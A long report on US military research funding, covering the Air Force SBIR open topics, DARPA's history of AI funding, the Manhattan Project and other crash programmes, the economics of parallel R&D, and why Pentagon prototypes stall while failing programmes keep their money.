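Open topics also attracted different firms. Applicants were more likely to be in a venture capital hub such as San Francisco, and 9.7% had already raised venture capital, against 2.3% of Conventional applicants. The programme might therefore have worked by reaching better start-ups, in which case the Air Force could have kept its narrow topics and tried to attract those firms to them. Howell and colleagues found that the results barely changed when they controlled for a firm's age, size and technology. Among 507 firms that had earlier applied to the Conventional programme, an Open win still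 raised the chance of a later Pentagon contract by about 15 percentage points. They also estimated how loosely officials had written each Conventional topic by measuring how widely its proposals differed, and found that winning increased patenting more in the looser topics. In these last two checks, however, the effect on venture capital was small or statistically uncertain, so part of that effect probably does come from which firms applied.

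### Repeat winners and the limits of the study

The least welcome result for the Air Force was that a Conventional award mainly helped a firm win more SBIR awards, which Howell and colleagues call lock-in. Critics have long complained of "SBIR mills", firms that live on these small contracts without selling much to the armed forces or to anyone else. A firm that has won once may have learned how to write proposals, hired staff to write them and gained a reputation with evaluators, none of which requires a useful product.

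The estimated effect for first-time winners is about three times the average, but only weakly significant. It falls to 3.2 points in the full set of proposals, where nearly half of the applicants went on to win repeatedly anyway. Open awards showed no such effect, and nearly all Open applicants in 2020 were new to the programme. But that was only the third year, and proposal-writing firms may need longer to move into a new scheme.

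The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) is more favourable to repeat winners. Its committee found that firms with more than five Phase 1 awards patented more and attracted more later funding than firms with fewer, and it asked Congress to stop restricting experienced applicants. Both findings can be true, because a firm can be valuable to the Pentagon even if its tenth award changes nothing. Good firms win more awards and also patent more, so comparing frequent and occasional winners mixes the effect of the awards with the quality of the firms. The cutoff method separates the two, but it shows only what one more award does for a firm near the cutoff. The committee also rarely found evidence that the Pentagon bought products directly from SBIR firms, though it attributed some of this to poor records.

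The Air Force study may miss some benefits of Conventional awards because it measures success by contracts, investment and patents, and the later contract need not involve the technology in the original proposal. If a Conventional winner solved the silver paint problem and the Air Force passed the recipe to Lockheed, the aircraft would improve, but the winner might get no contract, patent or investor, and the award would count as a failure. An earlier brief, *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2022), acknowledges that the Conventional programme may have benefits the researchers could not observe, and does not recommend a wholesale switch. The awards are also small and unclassified. A method that finds good software start-ups may not work for a submarine reactor, where the Navy knows what it wants and hardly anyone else has a use for it. Two of the economists also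 had government ties, Rathje as an Air Force employee and Howell as an unpaid adviser to the Pentagon for the research.

In 2022, without waiting for longer-term evidence, Congress required every part of the Pentagon with an SBIR programme to run at least one open topic a year. By 2023 such topics accounted for 41% of the Pentagon's small-business research awards, according to GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025). The same audit found that agencies disagreed about what "open" meant, and that three had labelled many topics as conventional that were as broad as other agencies' open ones. The National Academies committee wanted open topics to be optional, because small agencies struggled to review so many proposals and did not always find the specialists they needed. The programmes' legal authority ran to September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it through fiscal year 2031,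 according to Clouse (2026) in *AFWERX, SpaceWERX open new SBIR/STTR solicitations following reauthorization*. Agencies must now cap the number of Phase 1 proposals a firm can submit each year, according to AFWERX (2026), the Air Force office that runs the programme, which limits proposal mills whether they apply to open or conventional topics.

### The first AI laboratories

American military agencies used nearly all of these methods on AI, over a long enough period to see the results, but private money came first. In 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop on machine intelligence, and it gave $7,500. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the proposal carried weight because Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM had joined it. IBM then lost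 interest, and an internal report from about 1960 recommended against broad support for AI.

By then the armed services were funding AI research. The Air Force paid for most of the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J.C. Shaw that proved theorems in mathematical logic. At MIT, McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project in 1957 on a verbal agreement with the head of a laboratory that depended on military money. He gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return they supervised some of his graduate students.

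ARPA began funding computing research on a larger scale in 1962, when it opened an office for the field under the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider. The office supported large groups at MIT and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and later at Stanford. At MIT, about a third of a $2.3 million yearly budget went to AI, with few specific objectives. Licklider justified the spending by its eventual use in military command systems, but he and his successors backed people they trusted and let them choose their problems, without the milestones of the DARPA model. The National Research Council found that for ten to fifteen years, the leading researchers could treat their work as essentially free from immediate applications.

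Congress objected to this sort of arrangement during the Vietnam War. In November 1969 it passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". A year later Congress softened the test, requiring only a potential relationship in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. The free period in AI research seems to have ended gradually, since the National Research Council dates its end to somewhere between 1972 and 1977, though histories of AI often blame the amendment. Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, wanted to know what each project would do for the armed forces, and he would probably have asked without a law. The Stanford Research Institute, which had built Shakey, a robot that planned its own movements, was heavily criticised once its funders began to expect usable results, although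 Shakey's planning software has lasted.

### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA began Strategic Computing, a programme to speed up the whole of computing at once. Over the next ten years it spent more than $1 billion on chips, computer designs and AI software together, so that advances in one would be ready when another needed them. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, saw that Congress would not pay that much for a "technology base". According to the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, quoted in the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper thought the programme had to promise new weapons and capabilities by a certain date. It therefore had a showpiece for each service: a robotic vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for the Air Force's fighter pilots and battle-management software for the Navy.

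The Navy's project came closest to success, and staff at Pacific Fleet headquarters used its software to work out which ships could replace one that had dropped out. The pilot's assistant ran in simulators but was never used in combat. The Army's vehicle could follow a road slowly, but shadows and changing light interfered with its cameras, and DARPA stopped funding it in the late 1980s. Jacob Schwartz, who took charge of computing at DARPA in 1987, thought poorly of the AI work and cut its funding sharply, and more of the money went to supercomputers. War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, refers to the programme's "eventual collapse".

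Reviewers of Roland and Shiman's history disagree about the lesson. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no money, and wonders what DARPA might have achieved by backing networks instead. Bowen has the benefit of hindsight, and DARPA had funded much of the early research behind the internet, on which the web runs. *ARPA and SCI*, an online review essay, offers a better explanation, which is that it was too early for many of the goals. Computers of the 1980s were too slow for the vision software, and planning could not fix that by 1990. In the terms of Azoulay and colleagues, the technology was at the bottom of its S-curve, the stage their model is meant for, but DARPA had promised Congress results that come on the steep part.

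### Prizes for driverless vehicles

DARPA returned to driverless vehicles in March 2004 with a race across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. It offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle finished fastest, within a time limit and without human help. With a prize, the funder states the goal and pays only the winner, so the entrants rather than the funder bear the expense of failure. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon, got a little over seven miles before it stuck on an embankment, so DARPA paid no prize. The agency doubled the prize and ran the race again in October 2005 over 132 miles. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

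For $2 million in prize money, plus the cost of running the events, DARPA got a result that a large contractor had failed to deliver under Strategic Computing. This comparison overstates what the prize achieved, because universities and sponsors paid for most of the engineering, computers had improved enormously since the 1980s, and Carnegie Mellon's team drew on two decades of robotics that DARPA had helped to fund. Prizes also need a goal that anyone can check, and entrants who can bear the cost of losing. Howell and colleagues cite theoretical work by Che and others, which finds that when the funder has imperfect information, the right to a follow-on contract rewards innovation better than cash does. The desert race offered no such contract. Its entrants competed for prestige and, as it turned out, for a place in a new industry. Google hired Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team,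 and began its driverless car project in 2009.

### What military money kept alive

The clearest case is driverless vehicles, which had no commercial market in the 1980s and 1990s. After the Army's vehicle failed, Carnegie Mellon kept building experimental vans with Pentagon support. In 1989 one of them steered itself using a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units.

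DARPA and IBM both funded speech recognition. When DARPA stopped in 1976, IBM's research group under Frederick Jelinek continued with statistical methods like Dragon's. DARPA resumed funding in the mid-1980s, when its manager Charles Wayne began to test all funded teams on the same data and publish the scores, a practice that later spread through AI research. Logic-based AI was the most dependent on military money, since DARPA supplied most US support for AI from the 1960s to the 1990s.

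Neural networks, on which today's AI rests, fared worse. The Navy helped to pay for the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed at Cornell in 1957. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Seymour Papert argued that networks with a single layer were severely limited, and no one then knew how to train deeper ones. Federal funding dried up for about fifteen years, and Alspector and Dietterich hold the book partly responsible. Minsky and Papert also ran MIT's ARPA-funded AI laboratory. Because so few centres shared the money, a poor opinion of a field at one of them could do great damage.

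Some military funding for the field continued. The Office of Naval Research supported the 1986 work by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams that made it practical to train networks with several layers, and DARPA ran a neural network programme a few years later. But much of the later work was done outside military programmes. Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto in 1987, partly because he was reluctant to take military money. Researchers at AT&T, a telephone company, built networks that read handwriting. Alspector and Dietterich, who give DARPA generous credit, attribute the breakthrough of the 2010s to much larger data sets, better training methods and graphics processors. In 2012 Hinton's student Alex Krizhevsky won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin with a network trained on two graphics cards made for video games.

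## Crash programmes from the atomic bomb onward

A crash programme is a state engineering effort with a single goal, top priority and a budget large enough to pursue several approaches at once. DARPA, by contrast, spreads modest sums over many inventions and expects most of them to fail. When politicians ask for a new crash programme, as they did for energy in 2009 and do for AI today, they usually have the Manhattan Project in mind.

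### Several routes to one bomb

An atomic bomb needs kilograms of a material whose atoms split in a fast chain reaction. In 1941 physicists knew of two candidates, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so it is very hard to separate. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but a nuclear reactor, then called a pile, can make it from ordinary uranium.

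In October 1941 Roosevelt let Vannevar Bush find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not start production. By May 1942 the country was at war, and Bush asked the scientists in charge of each method for recommendations regardless of cost. According to the Department of Energy's history of the project (2010), they could not pick a front-runner among the four methods, so they recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible. The project added a fifth method, developed separately by the Navy, in 1944.

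| Route | How it works | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Spinning uranium gas throws the heavier atoms outwards | Vibration kept breaking the parts, and the project dropped it in November 1942 |
| Gaseous diffusion | Lighter atoms pass slightly faster through a barrier with millions of tiny holes | Nobody could make a good barrier, so in 1943 the project halved the plant's target to about 50% uranium-235 |
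| Electromagnetic separation | Magnets bend a beam of lighter atoms more sharply | The first four units ran together only in April 1944, four months late |
| Plutonium pile | A reactor turns ordinary uranium into plutonium, which chemists extract | Three large reactors went up at Hanford, Washington |
| Liquid thermal diffusion | Lighter atoms drift towards the hot side of a tall column | The Army ordered a plant with 2,142 columns in ninety days |

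The Manhattan Project first treated its methods of enriching uranium as competing options but later combined them in sequence. No single plant could enrich enough uranium in time, so the project planned to send slightly enriched material from the two diffusion plants to the electromagnetic plant for final enrichment.

### How Groves ran the project

The Army took over construction in the summer of 1942 and made a poor start. Colonel James Marshall, the first head, put off buying an excellent site in Tennessee while he studied it further, and nobody had the power to settle disputes between the Army and the scientists. On 17 September the Army gave the whole project to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon. Within two days he had secured the Tennessee site, later called Oak Ridge, and a higher priority rating for materials. In October he gave the physicists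 in Chicago a week to choose a reactor design, telling them that a wrong decision was better than none and that time was worth more than money.

The bomb project's priority let Groves take what he needed from the rest of the war economy. When the magnets at the electromagnetic plant needed more copper than the country could spare, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to make the coils.

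Private firms designed, built and ran the plants. DuPont, the chemical company, took on plutonium production after warning Groves that mass production by 1945 was unlikely, and possible only under the best circumstances. Because it had been accused of profiteering in the First World War, it accepted its costs plus a fee of one dollar, offered the government all its patents and promised to leave the bomb business afterwards. These terms were close to OSRD's rule of "no gain, no loss". DuPont also demanded full control of the plutonium work at Oak Ridge, and Groves agreed.

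Manufacturers normally test a new process in a small pilot plant, but Groves skipped that stage for most of the project to save time, which led to breakdowns. In late 1943 the first electromagnetic unit's vacuum tanks leaked, its welds broke, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted its magnets. Groves shut it down on 15 December and sent the coils back to the manufacturer.

Few members of Congress knew what they were paying for. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* says that the Secretary of War discouraged members who asked questions, and that congressional leaders gave his department essentially a "blank check" in February 1944. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946 (about $22 billion in 2008 dollars), while the first estimate, for 1942 to 1944, had been about $148 million.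 A peacetime programme that cost fifteen times its first estimate would have faced hearings and probably cancellation.

At its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of the country's gross domestic product, the same share as the Apollo programme. That share today would be more than $120 billion a year, equal to most of the Pentagon's research budget. Apollo lasted longer and cost $98 billion in 2008 dollars. In its peak year it took 2.2% of the federal budget, compared with 1% for the bomb project, because wartime budgets were so large.

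The project needed people on the same scale. Planners expected 13,000 residents at Oak Ridge, but the town had 75,000 by September 1945. Hanford reached 50,000 in the summer of 1944. Those figures include families, but the electromagnetic plant alone needed almost 22,000 workers. Many of them learned what they had been making from radio reports about Hiroshima.

### The switch to implosion

The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had to turn the uranium and plutonium into a weapon. A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass, so a bomb keeps its material in smaller pieces until it is fired. The simplest way to join them is with a gun that shoots one piece into another, and the laboratory planned to use this method for both uranium and plutonium.

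Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-240, which gives off stray neutrons. In a gun-type bomb, those neutrons would start the reaction early and melt the pieces before they met. Measurements on the first reactor-made samples confirmed the problem, and on 17 July 1944 the project gave up the plutonium gun. Hanford's plutonium would be useless for a bomb unless the laboratory found another method.

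Los Alamos already had another method, implosion, which used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides until it became dense enough to explode. Seth Neddermeyer had been working on it, but his superior gave it a low priority and his early tests did not squeeze evenly. In late 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann pointed out that faster compression would help. After July 1944 Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion, with one division for the bomb and another for its explosives. According to the Department of Energy, Groves told the Army's chief of staff in August that a uranium gun bomb would be ready by 1 August 1945, and that implosion bombs might come earlier if experiments went well. The first test of an implosion bomb succeeded on 16 July 1945. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima used the uranium gun, and the one dropped on Nagasaki used implosion.

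### Why several approaches at once

If each method has a 40% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is 40% with one method, 64% with two and 78% with three (1 − 0.6³). Each extra method adds less, about 24 percentage points for the second and 14 for the third. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, puts the expected cost of each route to bomb material in May 1942 at about $100 million. At these odds, a third route would be worth funding only if success were worth about $700 million or more.

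The gain shrinks if the approaches share a flaw. Suppose three teams design missiles around the same new fuel, and there is a 20% chance that the fuel will never burn steadily. Each missile can still have a 40% chance overall, if it has a 50% chance when the fuel is good. But the chance that at least one works is now 0.8 × (1 − 0.5³), or 70%. In general, if p is each approach's overall chance, f is the chance of the shared flaw and n is the number of approaches, then

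Chance of at least one success = (1 − f) × [1 − (1 − p/(1 − f))ⁿ]

| Approaches, each with a 40% chance | No shared flaw | 20% chance of a shared flaw | 50% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 60% | 48% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% | 50% |
| 5 | 92% | 78% | 50% |

If there is a 50% chance that all the approaches share a fatal flaw, adding more of them cannot raise the chance of success above 50%. The bomb project ran a small risk of this kind. The *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the laboratory's official history, notes that in April 1943 no experiment had fully confirmed the nuclear processes that the bomb relied on. It was "extremely unlikely", but possible, that physics ruled out an efficient explosion. In that case, every route to uranium and plutonium would have been worthless. The plutonium-240 problem was narrower because it did not affect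 the uranium gun.

The economist Richard Nelson, working at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, studied when parallel approaches are worthwhile. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he recommended them where the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. His 1961 article, which Scherer re-examines, used a new fighter aircraft as its example. In his example, a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design is good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is poor and needs $100 million and 50 months.

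One prototype therefore costs 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million on average. A second adds $10 million but raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%, which saves $12 million later on average. Two prototypes are therefore cheaper than one, and they are also faster. The table extends the calculation, and its last column includes a cost of $1 million per month, as Nelson did.

| Strategy | Average cost, $ million | Average time, months | Cost including time, $ million |
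|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Scherer added the last row of the table to object that Nelson had not considered building one prototype, testing it, and starting another only if the first was poor. That strategy is the cheapest in the table and the slowest. It costs $10.4 million less than building three at once but takes 19 months longer, so building three at once is better only if a month is worth more than about $540,000, which it may not be in peacetime.

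The project met only two of Nelson's three conditions, and the best defence of what Groves did is that each month was worth much more in the middle of a world war. The advance was large, and nobody knew which method would win. In December 1941 the favoured methods of enriching uranium were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge. Eleven months later the project cancelled the centrifuge, which has since become the preferred method of poorer countries. The project did not meet the third condition, because the approaches were expensive. The gaseous diffusion plant alone cost $500 million, and Groves ordered it before anyone had made a working barrier.

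### Polaris and the planning charts

In 1955 the Navy set up a Special Projects Office to build Polaris, a nuclear missile that a submerged submarine could fire more than a thousand miles. Many people thought it impossible. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960, and the programme became famous for its planning method, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT). Planners list every task, mark which ones depend on others, and make best-case, worst-case and most likely estimates of how long each will take. A computer then finds the chain of dependent tasks that takes longest, which sets the earliest finishing date.

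Firms and governments around the world copied PERT, and some writers still credit it for the missile. Chao (2026), a project management specialist, writes that it accelerated the schedule. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky disagrees. His study of the programme, *The Polaris System Development* (1972), treats PERT as a device for protecting the programme from outside interference as much as a management tool. In a later account, he argues that PERT contributed nothing directly to the technical success of Polaris. The myth that it did was still important, and the office cultivated it.

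The Navy office used computers and coloured charts to convince Congress and the Pentagon that its work was under control, so auditors left it alone and it won its battles for money and priority. "It mattered not whether the parts of the system functioned or even existed," Sapolsky wrote, as quoted in Laufer (2014). Without the secrecy and the war that had kept politicians away from Groves, the Navy used salesmanship to get the same freedom.

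Political skill explains how Polaris kept its funding better than it explains why the missile worked. The same skill can also keep auditors away from a bad project, and a study of one success cannot show how often that happens.

### The nuclear-powered aircraft and the missile shield

The Air Force began work on a nuclear-powered aircraft in May 1946. A reactor would replace burning fuel as the source of heat in a jet engine, so a bomber could stay up far longer than any ordinary aircraft. The Kennedy administration ended the programme in March 1961, after it had cost $1.04 billion. GAO's *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963) found that no aircraft had flown on nuclear power and that the contractors had not built a prototype.

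The nuclear aircraft programme also pursued parallel approaches. General Electric passed air straight through the reactor, while Pratt & Whitney used liquid metal to carry heat from the reactor to the engine. Engines ran on nuclear heat on the ground. But an aircraft reactor has to be small and light and still shield the crew from radiation. General Electric acknowledged in its own summary that this required vast improvements in existing technology, according to the Office of Scientific and Technical Information.

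The goal of the nuclear-powered aircraft programme also kept changing. GAO counted eight versions between April 1952 and March 1961, from a flight demonstration to a bomber to basic reactor research, and one of them lasted only about two months. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over nuclear work after the war, shared the cost almost equally and signed separate contracts with the same firms. The Commission once waited more than two years for a Pentagon decision it needed. The two agencies spent $17 million on facilities that hardly anyone used, including an $8 million test hangar in Idaho that served mainly for storage.

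In July 1959 the Pentagon's research director complained that the nuclear-powered aircraft programme had spent most of its money on "brute force and expensive approaches" and short cuts to an early flight. He thought an aircraft that could barely fly was still at least four years away. The Atomic Energy Commission was more hopeful. Its scientific advisers had judged that May that an experimental aircraft was possible. By then ballistic missiles could do much of the bomber's job. The Commission later argued that the work on heat-resistant materials and shielding had helped the space programme, though it could not put a value on the benefit.

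The Strategic Defense Initiative was larger and had the President's personal support. In March 1983 Ronald Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles useless. The programme pursued lasers, particle beams and interceptors in space and on the ground, and spent about $30 billion in ten years without fielding a shield. In 1993 the Clinton administration replaced it with a smaller effort aimed mainly at shorter-range missiles. The new effort drew on the Initiative's work on interceptors that destroy a missile by colliding with it.

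The Strategic Defense Initiative had no testable definition of success. A shield that stopped 99% of 10,000 warheads would still let 100 through, and only a nuclear war would have tested it fully. The Soviet Union could also answer any design with more missiles or with decoys. The Manhattan Project did not have this problem, because the physical properties of uranium were fixed.

### What separated the successes from the failures

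The Congressional Research Service compared the atomic bomb and Apollo programmes with federal energy research after the 1973 oil embargo, which cost $118 billion over 35 years and which most observers consider less successful. It points out that the bomb and the Moon landing each had one concrete goal and the government as the customer, while energy research had to provide secure supplies, protect the environment and produce things that private buyers would want. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* reports that a group of American and British researchers made the same point about customers in 2010.

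The bomb and Polaris each had one customer and a clear test of success. The bomb had to explode, and the missile had to leave the water and reach its range. The nuclear aircraft had two funders who kept changing its purpose, so even a successful flight might not have satisfied either of them. The missile shield had one customer but failed because it lacked a clear test of success.

A deadline seems less of an advantage. Groves worked to a wartime deadline, and the Navy hurried because of rivalry with the Soviet Union. But the nuclear aircraft programme also had early flight dates, and the Pentagon's research director blamed the programme's troubles on the hurry. Its designers worked on materials that could "fly soonest" and neglected the better reactor that a useful aircraft needed.

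The state of the physics probably mattered most, though "known physics" is a matter of degree. The bomb rested on some measurements that were still unconfirmed in 1943, while the nuclear-powered aircraft rested on reactors and jet engines that already existed. Crash programmes suit problems that get easier with more money and equipment, which was true of the bomb but not of the aircraft. If a plant separated too little uranium, Groves could build another or feed it from a second plant, and it did not matter that the buildings were half a mile long. More factories would not have made a reactor's shielding light enough to fly.

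These conditions come from a handful of cases whose outcomes were already known, and they may be results of success rather than causes of it. The Air Force told GAO that it had changed the aircraft's goals because its estimates of what was technically possible kept changing. Unstable goals may therefore have been a symptom of a hard problem as well as a cause of failure, since a programme that is going well has little reason to change its goals.

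### How the scientists lost control of the bomb

Scientists started the atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build one first. They had some bargaining power while Groves needed to recruit them. He planned to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory, but the physicists Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi objected. Groves promised that it would stay civilian through 1943, and it never became military.

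Elsewhere the scientists' influence shrank as the project moved from research to construction. The Department of Energy describes them as playing a "supporting role" in an Army enterprise after the reorganisation of mid-1942. Physicists at the University of Chicago, who had built the first reactor, complained that their laboratory was becoming a subsidiary of DuPont, and by 1944 they were mainly consultants to the company.

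The Manhattan Project's scientists had no say over the target. In August 1944 Groves and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, agreed that Germany might well surrender by the following summer, which would make Japan the probable target. Most of the scientists had joined to beat Germany, but the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, before a bomb was ready.

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the Secretary of War on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Soon after they heard, scientists in Chicago formed their own committee under the physicist James Franck (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). In *The Franck Report*, dated 11 June, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island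 in front of representatives of the United Nations. Under this proposal, the United States could then use the bomb on Japan if other countries and the American public agreed, perhaps after an ultimatum.

The Franck Report of June 1945 opposed a surprise atomic attack on Japan on grounds of state power as much as morality. It argued that secrecy could not protect the American lead for more than a few years, because foreign physicists already knew the basic science, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons. Even if control was hopeless and an arms race was coming, the United States had reason to delay it, since rivals would work less urgently until they knew that a bomb was possible. The report estimated that building a substantial American stockpile would take five or six years, and it favoured delaying the race until then. It also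 predicted that officials would feel obliged to use a weapon that had cost so much, but argued that the public would accept keeping it for extreme emergencies, as it accepted unused stocks of poison gas.

The scientists disagreed about using the bomb. On 16 June a panel of four leading project scientists, including Oppenheimer, advised that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb. A demonstration might also have failed or left Japan's leaders unmoved, and the United States had very few bombs. The Army dropped the first on Hiroshima on 6 August, without a specific warning.

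Franck's committee could argue its case only inside the project, not to Congress or the newspapers, because the state owned the plants and the material and the Espionage Act covered the committee's paper. Where the committee had written that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", a military censor changed the wording to refer only to considerations of military tactics, and he blotted out another sentence. Many project scientists had more success a year later, when they lobbied for the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, which put a civilian commission in charge.

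Franck and colleagues had predicted that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

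## Why some prototypes are never bought and some programmes never stopped

The Army both built the atomic bomb and was its customer, so the weapon went into use within weeks of its first test. Most prototypes have no customer waiting. A small firm can show the Pentagon a device that works and never receive an order, while a large programme that is years late keeps its funding. Both happen partly because the Pentagon plans its spending about two years ahead. An invention that is ready sooner than expected has no money set aside for it, and planners have to budget for a big weapon before anyone knows what it will cost.

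### Why a working prototype can go unbought

Suppose the microwave truck brings down its drones on a test range in March 2027. The Army then needs procurement money to equip whole brigades with it. Each service drafts a five-year spending plan, the Defense Secretary's staff review it in the second half of the year, and the President sends the first year of it to Congress the following February. By March 2027 the Army has already submitted its request for fiscal 2028, so the first budget that could include the trucks is fiscal 2029's, which starts in October 2028. If Congress is four months late, as it was with the 2026 budget, the money arrives in February 2029, 23 months after the test.

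A start-up with 60 engineers, each costing $250,000 a year, would spend about $29 million in that time without selling a truck. A large prime contractor can move its engineers to another contract while it waits, but the start-up has to persuade investors that the order will come.

The Army could reserve procurement money before the test. But if only one prototype in four succeeds, and each needs $100 million for a first order, reserving money for all four ties up $300 million that the Army will not need and other offices could use. Officials can also ask Congress to let them move money between budget lines during the year, but the money must come from a colleague's programme.

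Written requirements cause a second delay. The services normally buy weapons to meet a document that sets out what a force needs and how well the equipment must perform. If the Army's document specifies a missile that destroys drones at five kilometres, a microwave truck that works at one kilometre fails to meet it, even if each shot costs almost nothing. In November 2025 the Defense Secretary ordered the Pentagon to scrap its central system for setting requirements and gave the services 90 days to start reviewing their own. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), it is too soon to see results.

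The truck also needs an owner to train crews, stock spare parts and give up something else to pay for them. The office that funded the prototype commands no troops, and the air defence officers who do may already have a missile programme to protect. A DARPA manager typically looks for an owner towards the end of a project, when the next one or two budgets are already closed. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that few programmes had an agreement with the people who would use the product.

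Some prototypes stall because they are not ready. The Pentagon has a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, for prototypes and purchases that should take no more than five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 had several immature technologies, and some have ended without producing anything soldiers could use. Better budgeting would not have helped them. Other prototypes should never have reached production, such as the faulty headsets that the Army bought from Microsoft, nearly 10,000 of which are going into storage.

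### Why a failing programme keeps its money

A programme of record, which has its own continuing line in the defence budget, is in a much stronger position than a prototype because it stays in each year's plan unless somebody argues for removing it. Its sponsors therefore have good reason to get it into the plan early. GAO found that the planning process requires long-range commitments before officials understand a programme's costs and technology, and encourages them to spend quickly so as not to lose the money to another programme. The Navy ordered six Constellation-class frigates, under contract options worth more than $3.4 billion, before it had finished their basic and functional design. In November 2025 it cancelled four of them.

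A low first estimate can trap the state even if everyone acts sensibly afterwards. The table shows, in billions of dollars, the example of a weapon that is worth $12 billion to the Army and that its promoters say will cost $10 billion.

| Review | Spent so far | Estimated cost to finish | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Year 3 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Year 6 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Year 9 | 15 | 7 | 22 |

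At every review, finishing the weapon would cost less than the $12 billion it is worth, and cancelling it would not recover the money already spent, so officials are right to continue each time. Yet the state ends up paying $22 billion in total. Reluctance to admit a mistake makes the overspending worse, but it would happen even without that reluctance. The state can avoid it by learning the true cost while little has been spent. GAO reports that leading commercial companies reconsider each product at least every six months, and hold back the largest sums until they have tested a basic version that customers would want.

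The Pentagon plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion on the 104 costly programmes in GAO's annual assessment. Of the 72 major ones with cost data, 46 became more expensive in a year, by $122 billion in total, while 16 became cheaper, by $47 billion. Some of the increase comes from larger orders, such as more Ford-class aircraft carriers, rather than overruns. The average time to deliver a first usable capability has passed twelve years, and GAO expects it to grow because several late programmes have not set new dates.

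Congress has tried to make cancellation the default for programmes with the worst cost overruns. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, a programme whose unit cost rises far enough above its baseline must end unless the Defense Secretary certifies that it is essential and that no cheaper alternative would meet the need. Sentinel, the Air Force's replacement for its land-based nuclear missiles, exceeded that threshold in January 2024. The Pentagon certified it that summer, and the Air Force is now restructuring it. In June 2025 GAO put its cost at more than $129 billion, nearly $35 billion above the first estimate.

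Programmes do sometimes stop, but usually late. GAO's latest examples are the frigate, stopped after more than five years of development, the Army's M-10 Booker armoured vehicle, after more than seven, and the ground control system for the newest GPS satellites, after more than thirteen. The Space Force spent over $7 billion on the control system before giving up on it in April 2026. It will upgrade the old system instead, and cannot fully use some of the most advanced features of satellites already in orbit.

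### Districts, suppliers and lobbyists

Large programmes also have defenders outside the Pentagon. A contractor that buys parts in many states gives many members of Congress a reason to protect its weapon. Rockwell placed subcontracts for the B-1 bomber in 48 states, and President Reagan revived the aircraft in 1981, four years after President Carter had cancelled it. But the subcontracts had not stopped Carter, and Reagan had campaigned on rearming against the Soviet Union. In *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991), the political scientist Kenneth Mayer found little evidence that the Pentagon hands out contracts to win votes. Districts probably matter more when a factory is about to close, because by then the workers know their jobs are at risk and can call their representatives.

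The shrinking number of suppliers is better documented. At a 1993 dinner that the industry named the Last Supper, Pentagon leaders warned defence executives that the budget could not support all their companies. A wave of mergers followed. According to a 2022 Pentagon review of competition, the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors had fallen from 51 in the 1990s to five. Suppliers of tactical missiles had fallen from 13 to three, makers of fixed-wing aircraft from eight to three, and satellite makers from eight to four.

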